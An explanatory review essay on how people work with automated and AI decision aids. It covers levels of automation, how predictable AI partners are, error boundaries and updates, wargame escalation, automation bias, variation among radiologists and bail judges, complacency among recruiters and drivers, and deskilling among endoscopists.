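Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, whose nuclear control-room experiment started the dispute over the lumberjack effect, deny that the level of automation helps forecast how people will perform in complex work. It should at least do that if it is the right variable. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they return to the meta-analysis of 18 experiments and single out the four whose participants were not students. Those participants were air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel.

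The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance averaged about 0.5 across the whole meta-analysis. In these four experiments it was 0, 1, 0 and −0.82, an average close to zero. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a return to manual control, and it showed no relation there either.

Four experiments are too few to settle much, especially when two of them had nearly opposite results and the zeros may appear only because the method counts non-significant differences as ties. They provide little evidence either way about whether levels predict performance among professionals.

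Jamieson and Skraaning have a better argument from practice. Several airlines once based their cockpit policies on a strict ladder of automation levels. A working group for the American aviation regulator found that these airlines abandoned the ladder after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a ladder. The new policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Oil drilling engineers reached a similar verdict at a workshop in 2014. When a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger reviewed two well-known scales and asked whether anybody present found them useful, nobody did.

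The airlines' difficulty is the same one that made it impossible to rank two versions of the hospital software. Turning on one more function while leaving the rest unchanged could still have a consistent effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning concede that levels may give useful predictions for simple work. Their argument also counts against replacing levels with anticipation. They expect teamwork and trust to play some part in how people work with automation, but warn that a theory built on any single factor would be as narrow as the one they reject. They consider highly complex systems "essentially unpredictable" and think designers learn more from realistic trials than from general models of any kind.

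### Forecasting the landings of a person and an AI

A video game experiment shows how much harder an AI can be to predict than a human, even when both play equally well. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students in Switzerland to predict whether a spaceship would land safely between two flags on the moon. The students first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator, and guessed how each would end. They earned money for correct guesses but got no feedback during the task.

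The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the person succeeded equally often, but the two flew quite differently. The person tended to steady the ship above the landing area and then bring it down. The AI, which had learned on its own by playing many games, tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship along the ground until it was between them.

About half of the students knew who was flying. The table shows how often each group guessed right.

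| Landings to forecast | Told who was flying | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the AI | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Successes by the person | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Failures by the AI | 54.2% | 57.5% |
| Failures by the person | 65.9% | 66.2% |

The AI was harder to predict in every comparison, even for students who didn't know who was flying, so the cause was probably the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than prejudice about machines.

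Kandul and colleagues point out that all these results are better than the 50% a coin toss would give, but always predicting success would have been right 60% of the time, because that is the share of landings that succeeded. When weighted by the share of successes and failures, the informed students' accuracy was 68% for the person and 59% for the AI. So even after watching more than half of the AI's flight, they predicted its landings no better than someone who always said "success".

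The students' guesses did contain a little information. A forecaster who knows only that 60% of landings succeed gets a Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster also knew a student's guess and how often such guesses come true, the score could improve to about 0.234 when the AI was flying and 0.210 when a person was. The guesses could therefore improve the score by roughly five times as much when a person was flying.

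The students didn't notice this and expected to have done equally well with both pilots. Those who had landed more often themselves were no better at forecasting, but each extra 10 percentage points of successful landings went with about 2 points more confidence in their forecasts. A hospital that puts its best diagnosticians in charge of checking the software may likewise be wrong to assume that skill at diagnosis makes them better at predicting what the software will do.

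The result has several limitations. The students had about an hour with an unfamiliar game, and without feedback they couldn't learn what the AI's sliding landings usually led to. The equal success rates were also artificial, since the AI was naturally much better at the game than most people. An AI that landed 95% of the time would be easy to forecast, however oddly it flew, because predicting success would nearly always be right. The experiment shows that two equally capable partners can differ a good deal in how predictable they are to an observer, but because it never varied the level of automation, it doesn't show that this difference matters more than the level does.

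### Learning where a system goes wrong

To decide when to override a system, a person needs some idea of its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2019, people decided case by case whether to rely on an AI's recommendation. People and AI did better together when the boundary was simple than when it was complex, and when the AI erred consistently on one kind of case rather than partly at random. So people may work better with one system than with another that is equally accurate. The heart drug makes a simple and consistent boundary, so the doctor who knew about it could avoid most of the software's errors.

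Designers can also help people find the boundary without changing the system. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who must decide whether to land a probe. They studied six charts of the planned descent, made a judgement, saw whether an AI agreed, and then made the final decision. For 90 participants, the AI was always right. For another 90, it was right in 60% of cases and failed under one particular condition, which nobody told them about.

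Some participants went straight to the charts. Others first saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Those who had this background made better judgements before and after seeing the AI's advice, and were better at recognising when the AI failed. Their trust in it also matched its reliability more closely.

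The level of automation was the same for everyone, so it can't explain the difference. But the background participants received covered the landing as well as the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the task better. The groups were also small, with about 15 people for each version. Each participant made only ten decisions, so those who had the unreliable AI saw only about four failures each.

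A boundary can also be visible in the data without helping users, as with the link Zhou and colleagues found between language models' errors and question difficulty. A designer who finds a clear pattern in the errors still has to test whether users act on it.

Even a boundary that users know well can move when the AI is updated. Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team worse if the new version errs on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. In the hospital example, suppose an update corrects every error on patients who take the heart drug but introduces errors on the 5% of patients who have kidney disease, none of whom take the drug. The software's error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But the doctor still decides alone for patients on the drug, which leads to wrong treatment for 2% of all patients, and now also accepts wrong advice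 for the 5% with kidney disease, so the joint error rate rises from 2% to 7%.

If the manufacturer tells the doctor about the change, the doctor can decide alone for the kidney patients instead, and the joint error rate falls to 1%. Alternatively, the manufacturer could release a more modest update that corrects half of the old errors and adds no new ones. If the doctor carried on as before, they would still get 2% wrong, so the update would at first neither help nor harm. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of update compatible.

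The incompatible update raises the error rate and also makes it hard to forecast. A forecaster using last year's ward records would expect 2%, and one using the manufacturer's tests would expect an improvement, so neither would expect 7%.

### When the parties are opponents

Anticipation matters between rivals as well as partners. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American policy research institute RAND, examines this. It draws on a wargame, in which people play the opposing sides of an imagined conflict. The conflict was non-nuclear, and the players had AI and autonomous systems among their forces and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

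Players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and commitment. The level of automation therefore determined how the systems would behave and also gave the other side something to interpret. Such a signal works only if the opponent can see the setting and understands why the player chose it.

Deterrence used to depend on people on one side understanding people on the other. When both sides also use machines that make decisions, misreading becomes more likely because people also have to interpret machines, and machines have to interpret both people and each other. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example, a commander may hold back ships as a gesture, but a system that tracks only positions and speeds may register them only as an easier target.

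In the game, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation. In a hypothetical exchange where two systems answer each other once a second, and each response is 10% stronger than the last, the responses are more than ten times as strong after 25 seconds. An officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening has no chance to correct the misunderstanding that started the exchange. If human commanders made the same responses an hour apart, they would have about a day to correct it.

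A wargame can show how things might go wrong, but it can't show how often they would. The players were also imagining how future systems would behave, and RAND calls its work exploratory. More recent exercises use AI as players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe one that simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. Without that knowledge, an opponent would have to forecast an AI's next move from its past behaviour alone, and real crises are too rare to provide much of a record.

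The comparison with teamwork also has limits, because Klein and colleagues assume that the parties intend to work together, whereas opponents often gain from being hard to predict. Rivals do share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, so mutual anticipation matters most for the signals meant to prevent one.

### The reply from those who defend levels

Defenders of levels, such as Kaber and Endsley, can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. The designer has to decide whether the person or the machine acts, however well they anticipate each other, and the National Academies list this as one reason levels remain central to design. That decision also determines how useful anticipation is.

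Take the original sepsis software again, which is wrong for the 10% of patients on the heart drug. The doctor may have to approve each treatment, or may have only a short time to veto it and get to half of the patients on the drug before the time runs out, or may have no say at all. The joint error rates would be:

| Arrangement | Doctor knows about the drug | Doctor doesn't know and accepts everything |
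|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each treatment | 2% | 10% |
| Doctor can veto, but only in time for half | 6% | 10% |
| Software acts alone | 10% | 10% |

Knowing about the drug prevents eight errors per hundred patients in the top row, four in the middle row and none in the bottom row. The level of automation makes a large difference, but only if the doctor knows about the drug. In this example at least, it makes no sense to ask whether the knowledge or the level matters more, because each has an effect only in combination with the other.

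The defenders also argue that anticipation tends to fall as the level rises, because people lose situation awareness. The National Academies add that a clear display of the system's workings helps only if people look at it, and people with other tasks often don't. If so, a designer can't raise the level without reducing anticipation, and the level remains a useful indication of how likely people are to foresee a failure. But the evidence for this decline is the same mixed evidence as for the lumberjack effect, so the indication is uncertain, particularly when the people are professionals.

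The two positions differ less for systems whose level of automation changes during use. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, where the person does. A person who sets the level knows when a change is coming and can prepare for it. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and a lower workload, and that people preferred it, although few studies had compared the two types. This fits Klein and colleagues' warning about machines that adapt on their own. With adaptable automation, however, an operator may be too busy to change the level when a change would help most.

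No experiment described here independently varied the level of automation and people's ability to anticipate the system in the same task. Srivastava and colleagues held the level constant and changed what people knew, while most experiments on levels did the reverse. A fair test would give some participants a good account of the error boundary and others none, at each of several levels. It should also run long enough that participants who only watch would start to forget what they were told, if the defenders are right about the loss of awareness.

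## How differently people respond to the same system

If every doctor responded to the sepsis software in the same way, its advice would bring their decisions closer together, as supporters of automation expect. But if some doctors accept advice that others reject, their decisions may stay as far apart as before or move further apart.

A short calculation shows when each of these happens. Suppose several doctors estimate the same patient's risk of sepsis, then see the software's figure and move some fraction w of the way towards it. A doctor who ignores the software has a w of 0, and one who copies it has a w of 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the doctors' first estimates, and d the distance between their average and the software's figure. If w has nothing to do with a doctor's first estimate, then

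variance of the final estimates = σ² × average of (1 − w)² + d² × variance of w

The first term shrinks as the doctors rely more on the software. The second term is zero if they all rely on it equally, and otherwise grows with the square of d, which measures how surprising the advice is.

Suppose doctors' first estimates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On one ward, every doctor moves halfway to the software's figure. On another, half the doctors copy the figure and half ignore it, so average reliance is the same on both wards.

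| Software's figure | Standard deviation if all move halfway | Standard deviation if half copy and half ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 16.6 |

On the divided ward, advice narrows the spread between doctors when the software's figure is close to their average and widens it when the two are more than about 14 points apart. The doctors therefore differ most when the advice is surprising, which is also when it could help most if it is right.

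### Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective override

Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting ones that are right. Psychologists call the corresponding tendencies automation bias and algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely on a system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion as a tendency to prefer one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm deserves more weight.

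A person can avoid both errors by overriding selectively, which means rejecting mainly wrong recommendations. The table compares three users of a system that answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting the system's answer always corrects it if it was wrong and always introduces an error if it was right.

| User | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors in the end | Accuracy |
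|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Overrides 100 answers at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 180 | 82% |
| Overrides 100 answers selectively | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 40 | 96% |

The two users who override the system do so equally often, but one makes more than four times as many errors as the other. A manager who tracks only override rates couldn't tell them apart.

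### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall somewhere in between. They tested this in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly or fully obscured picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. On average, participants switched 23% of the time.

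The researchers scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the rate of switching rose and then fell as scores increased, as expected. It went from an estimated 20% at the lowest score up to 25%, then down to 16%, after allowing for age, education, country and other factors.

The fall at the end is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give 16% for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, they give 19% or 20%, about the same as for complete beginners. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts that more background in AI goes with more switching.

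Ideal participants would switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, but never from a correct answer to wrong advice. The switching rates on the curve combine both kinds of switch, so they don't show whether people in the middle were more prone to over-reliance or made better use of the advice.

Knowing someone's background in AI also hardly helps to predict what they will do in a single case. Suppose half of a group switches 20% of the time and the other half 25%, a difference as large as the curve's whole rise. Knowing which half each person belongs to, rather than only the group average, improves a forecaster's Brier score from 0.1744 to 0.1738. Other characteristics had effects of a similar size. People who got all five practice rounds right were 5 or 6 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer than people who got none right. The participants were members of the public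 doing an unfamiliar task, and specialists may differ from one another in other ways.

### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of radiologists. One of the study's senior authors said of the radiologists that "some are helped while others are hurt by" AI.

In the study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each of 15 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. They saw the AI's probabilities for some readings but not others. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and a reference value.

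Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. The range was much wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from an improvement of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each radiologist read only 60 cases in most of the study. After a correction for this, average error fell by 0.47 points for the half who benefited more from AI and rose by 0.36 for the other half.

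The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, using their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools before. They used a model combining all three factors to divide the radiologists into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other by 0.09, so the model did not identify those who gained more. However, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result rules out a strong predictor but not a modest one.

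Skill without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit from it either, but radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. A hospital that wants to forecast the quality of its diagnoses can therefore predict each radiologist's accuracy with AI fairly well from their accuracy without it, even if it cannot predict whom the AI will help.

If the benefit of AI is unrelated to a radiologist's initial skill, AI adds a new source of differences between radiologists. The middle half of radiologists spanned 1.95 points in their unassisted error and 0.80 points in how much AI changed it. Combining the two gives √(1.95² + 0.80²), or about 2.11 points, so the spread would be about 8% wider with AI than without. This estimate is rough because both spans include some chance variation, but it provides no evidence that the advice made radiologists more alike.

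The quality of the AI's predictions made a much larger difference than anything the researchers knew about the radiologists. When the AI was within 20 points of the reference value, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by about 17. Cases where an AI is badly wrong may be unusual in other ways too, so the AI's error may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that these radiologists, like the nurses in the earlier experiment, often failed to recognise bad predictions.

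### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions show how professionals use advice in their everyday work. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It then recommends release or detention, and a judge decides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

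A judge may see more misconduct just by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that group with the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk. Some of the algorithm's 80 were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if free. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate their misconduct from the cases of judges who had released nearly everyone with such scores.

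Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. They report the same percentages of judges in the 2025 journal version.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of one point, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

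The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, like the two users in the table who overrode equally often. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. For their overrides to be useful, people therefore have to know which parts of their extra information matter.

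As with the radiologists, years of experience did not distinguish the better judges from the worse ones, nor did political affiliation or demographic characteristics. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Law enforcement experience might be a real predictor, but the researchers found it by comparing several characteristics of 62 judges in one city, so it may not hold elsewhere.

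In other work, the override rate has been more informative. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. The rate is easy to measure, so it could be useful where this pattern holds, but an organisation would have to check that it does.

### Does help narrow the gaps?

Advice can also make people more alike if it helps weaker performers most, since they make more mistakes that the system could correct. Natali, Marconi and colleagues found this pattern in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), a study of 46 master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles. The students first answered alone. Then 22 received AI advice individually, and 24 received it in teams of four. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to give the right answer to 13 puzzles (68%).

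Individuals and teams that scored lower before the advice gained more from it. The correlation between initial score and gain was −0.55, and each additional 10 points of initial accuracy went with a gain 4.3 points smaller. On this estimate, two students who began 20 points apart would finish about 11 points apart.

Luck could produce part of this pattern. Suppose two equally able students try the 19 puzzles, and one happens to solve 12 while the other solves 8. On a fresh attempt, each would probably solve about 10. The student who first solved 8 would seem to gain two and the other to lose two, even without help. The effect was probably smaller in the experiment, because the students answered the same puzzles twice and may have kept a lucky first answer. But Natali and colleagues measured both the starting score and the gain on one set of puzzles, so they can't separate luck from real levelling.

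Measuring people's unassisted error and their improvement on the same cases can be misleading. When the radiology researchers did this, each extra point of error seemed to go with 0.31 points more improvement, but they no longer found a significant relation when they used different X-rays for the two measurements. The levelling among the students may still be real, but an experiment would need to measure error and improvement on separate sets of puzzles to establish it.

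A real narrowing of the gap between weak and strong students can also come from copying the AI. A student who copied every answer would score 68%, whatever their starting ability. Students who worked with the AI individually finished at 69% on average, though they may not have got there by copying. If everyone copied, they would all get the same score but fail the same six puzzles, so their errors would coincide like those of the bank's single model.

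### Groups and individuals

Organisations sometimes hope to reduce individual differences by having people decide together. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested how groups use advice. They asked online participants to predict whether real defendants had reoffended within two years, with help from COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

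| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Decided correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were not significantly more accurate, because COMPAS was right for only 57% of the cases in the pool, so the extra mistakes from following it when it was wrong cancelled most of the benefit of following it when it was right. If the system were right 90% of the time and people relied on it in the same way, groups would be correct in about 72% of cases and individuals in about 61%, though people might change their habits with a better system. Greater reliance can therefore make groups more or less accurate than individuals, depending on how accurate the system is.

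Groups varied almost as much as individuals in how often they agreed with the AI. The standard deviation was 26 percentage points among individuals and 24 among groups. Each person or group made only six decisions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 20 points for individuals and 18 for groups. Removing that chance variation leaves real differences with standard deviations of about 17 and 16 points. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging cases relied on the AI less, but that didn't make them more accurate.

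By contrast, Natali and colleagues found that teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The timing of the advice may explain the difference. Natali and colleagues' students committed to an answer before seeing any advice, while participants in Chiang and colleagues' experiment saw the recommendation from the start, and some groups opened their discussion with it or used it to settle a disagreement. Within the puzzle experiment, teams that discussed the problem before seeing the advice also relied on it less than teams that saw it first. But there were only six teams, and the two experiments used different tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

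### Forecasting a person's response

Differences between people need not make joint outcomes unpredictable if an organisation can forecast how each person will respond. But the traits listed on a CV are a poor basis for such forecasts. Years of experience did not predict which radiologists benefited or which judges overrode well, and it wasn't a reliable predictor in the tests of nurses either. Knowledge of AI predicted some of the switching in the aircraft experiment, but too little to forecast individual decisions.

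Some features of the situation are more useful for predicting how people will respond. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. A court that introduces recommendations can thus expect decisions to shift in a known direction, even if it can't tell which judges will change theirs.

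Knowing when a judge faces re-election can also help predict how the judge will respond to algorithmic advice, even without knowing anything about the judge's character. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

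The best evidence of how a particular person will use a system is their own record with it. The radiology researchers recommend testing each radiologist with the AI on cases like those they will see in practice. The number of cases needed depends on how much people differ. The two users in the earlier table who override 10% of answers would each override about 10 in 100 cases. About eight of the selective user's overrides would be correct, compared with only about one for the user who overrides at random, so a manager who knew the right answers could easily distinguish them.

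Differences among real professionals can be much harder to detect. The average bail judge in the study released about 500 defendants, so the standard error of that judge's misconduct rate was about 1.6 percentage points. Judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of only 2.4 points. The researchers could therefore estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but for most judges they couldn't reliably tell whether that judge did.

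A hospital that tests its radiologists regularly can still forecast their accuracy with AI reasonably well, as long as their reliance on it doesn't change much between tests. Forecasting is harder for a regulator that writes one rule for every hospital. A rule that lets staff override the AI will improve decisions in some hospitals and worsen them in others, and none of the traits researchers have tested reliably predicts which.

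## How people's behaviour changes with experience

Testing radiologists with the AI shows how they use it at the time of the test. A forecast based on the test becomes inaccurate if their habits later change, and how serious this is depends on whether the change stops. Suppose the sepsis software is wrong for 10% of patients. In the first month the doctors catch 90% of its errors and never reject a correct recommendation, so the joint error rate is 1%. If they become less careful and the share they catch drops to 60% and stays there, the joint error rate rises to 4%, and the hospital has to correct its forecast once. If the share keeps falling by five percentage points a month, the joint error rate rises by half a point a month, and a forecast based on figures from six months ago is three points too low while the decline lasts.

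People may check a system less because it has been reliable, and turn that attention to something else. They may also take more risks because the task feels safer, and may lose skills they no longer practise.

### Checking less after good results

Complacency can begin with sensible reasoning. A doctor who knows nothing about the software might start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After n correct recommendations in a row, the doctor's estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is 1 ÷ (n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. If checking is worthwhile only when that chance is at least 2%, the doctor stops after 49 correct recommendations. When the true error rate is 5%, about 8% of doctors will find that the first 49 recommendations are all correct and stop checking when they should continue. Their behaviour is then stable, but they are unlikely to discover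 their mistake because they no longer check.

Employers often tell people how accurate a system is, so they don't have to work it out from experience. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models what a recruiter does with that knowledge. Each candidate is either suitable or not, and the AI gives a score s between 0 and 1. Scores for suitable candidates have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and scores for unsuitable ones have the density a·(1 − s)^(a−1). The number a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score contains no information, and as a grows, the scores of suitable candidates crowd towards 1 and those of unsuitable ones towards 0. If a share p of all candidates is suitable, Bayes' rule gives

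P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can decide on the basis of this probability, P, or examine the résumé first. A correct decision is worth 1, and examining the résumé subtracts C from that value. In the model, an examination always reveals the right answer, so examining is worth 1 − C. Relying on the score is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore examines the résumé only when P lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI more often gives scores that put P outside that range, so the recruiter examines fewer résumés.

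The table shows the results when half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1. The AI's own accuracy is the share of candidates it would get right if the recruiter accepted everyone with a score above 0.5.

| AI's own accuracy | Résumés the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

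Improving the AI from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter checks less and the better scores don't fully make up for it. Improving the AI beyond 85% makes the decisions better again. This result depends on C, the effort of checking. When C is 0.3, the improvement from 75% to 85% reduces wrong decisions from 9.0% to 7.1%. The assumption that people never make mistakes when they check also makes working with a weak AI seem better than it would be in practice.

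Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and judged the candidates only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received either no AI help or recommendations from one of three systems, chosen at random, and those with AI knew how accurate their system was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback. The results below come from the other 32 and are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

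| Help | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI that is right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI that is right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI that is almost always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% system clearly spent less time than those with the 75% system. They were also slightly less accurate, but the difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

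The paper's title also doesn't quite fit the figures. Recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI, so the experiment gives better evidence that weaker AI made people look harder than it does that stronger AI made them careless. Recruiters with the 85% system could also have been right 85% of the time by copying it, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

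The behaviour of recruiters with the weaker AI in Dell'Acqua's study seems to have settled quickly. Dell'Acqua concludes that they learned to work with the AI and improved, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was almost the same in the first 16 scored résumés (0.295 points on the ten-point scale) as in the last 16 (0.302). The extra time they spent on each résumé fell from about 12 seconds to 8. The whole job took roughly an hour, so we can infer little from it about what happens over months.

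Over longer periods, people may become less complacent when they see a system make errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Where users learn about errors, they may therefore check more after each one and then check less again. The amount of checking would stay within some range, but a forecaster would need to know how recently an error had occurred to predict where in that range it fell.

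### Using the freed attention for something else

A driver whose car steers itself may text more, or set off on a long drive while tired. Such responses, which traffic researchers call behavioural adaptation, can cancel out a safety gain. Suppose a driver is distracted 10% of the time and is five times as likely to crash in a distracted minute as in an attentive one. If an attentive minute counts as one unit of risk, the average risk per minute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4. Automation that halves both risks reduces the average to 0.7 if the driver's habits stay the same. But if the driver becomes distracted 45% of the time, the average returns to 1.4.

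The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has studied how such habits develop. In a 2020 study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers drove cars with different driver-assistance systems for a month. By the end of the month, those whose car helped with steering as well as speed were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or looking at a phone. In a later study of Tesla's Autopilot, 14 drivers learned over about a month to answer the car's attention reminders quickly, usually by nudging the wheel, which stops the reminder even if the driver is still thinking about something else.

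These studies found that behaviour drifted over the first weeks, but they followed small groups and were too short to establish where the drift ends. There is reason to expect a limit, since a driver can be distracted for at most the whole drive, and a car that requires a response at regular intervals forces some attention to the controls. But the limit may differ between drivers, since only one of the two groups that Dunn and colleagues recorded did more side tasks with the automation on. A manufacturer that waits for habits to settle would still have to measure them separately for different kinds of driver.

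### Judges who went back to old habits

Experience can also lead people to use a system less. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. The judges changed how they set bail, and pretrial releases rose slightly, but both changes eroded as the judges returned to their previous habits.

Supporters of such scores expected them to cause a sharp and lasting fall in the number of people in jail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later research found either no fall or a much smaller one, largely because judges varied widely in how far they followed the scores.

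A court that forecast future releases from the first months under the law would have expected too many. If judges return fully to their old habits, their decisions from before the score existed become a better basis for forecasts. Their behaviour would then be stable, but the score would have almost no effect on the outcome, and the variation between judges that it was supposed to reduce would return.

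### Loss of skill among endoscopists

Loss of skill is harder to notice than reduced use, because it shows only when people work without the system. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off.

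The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

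But other things besides the software changed between the two periods the study compared. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower than before, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Busier doctors might also have hurried, and Zhou points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

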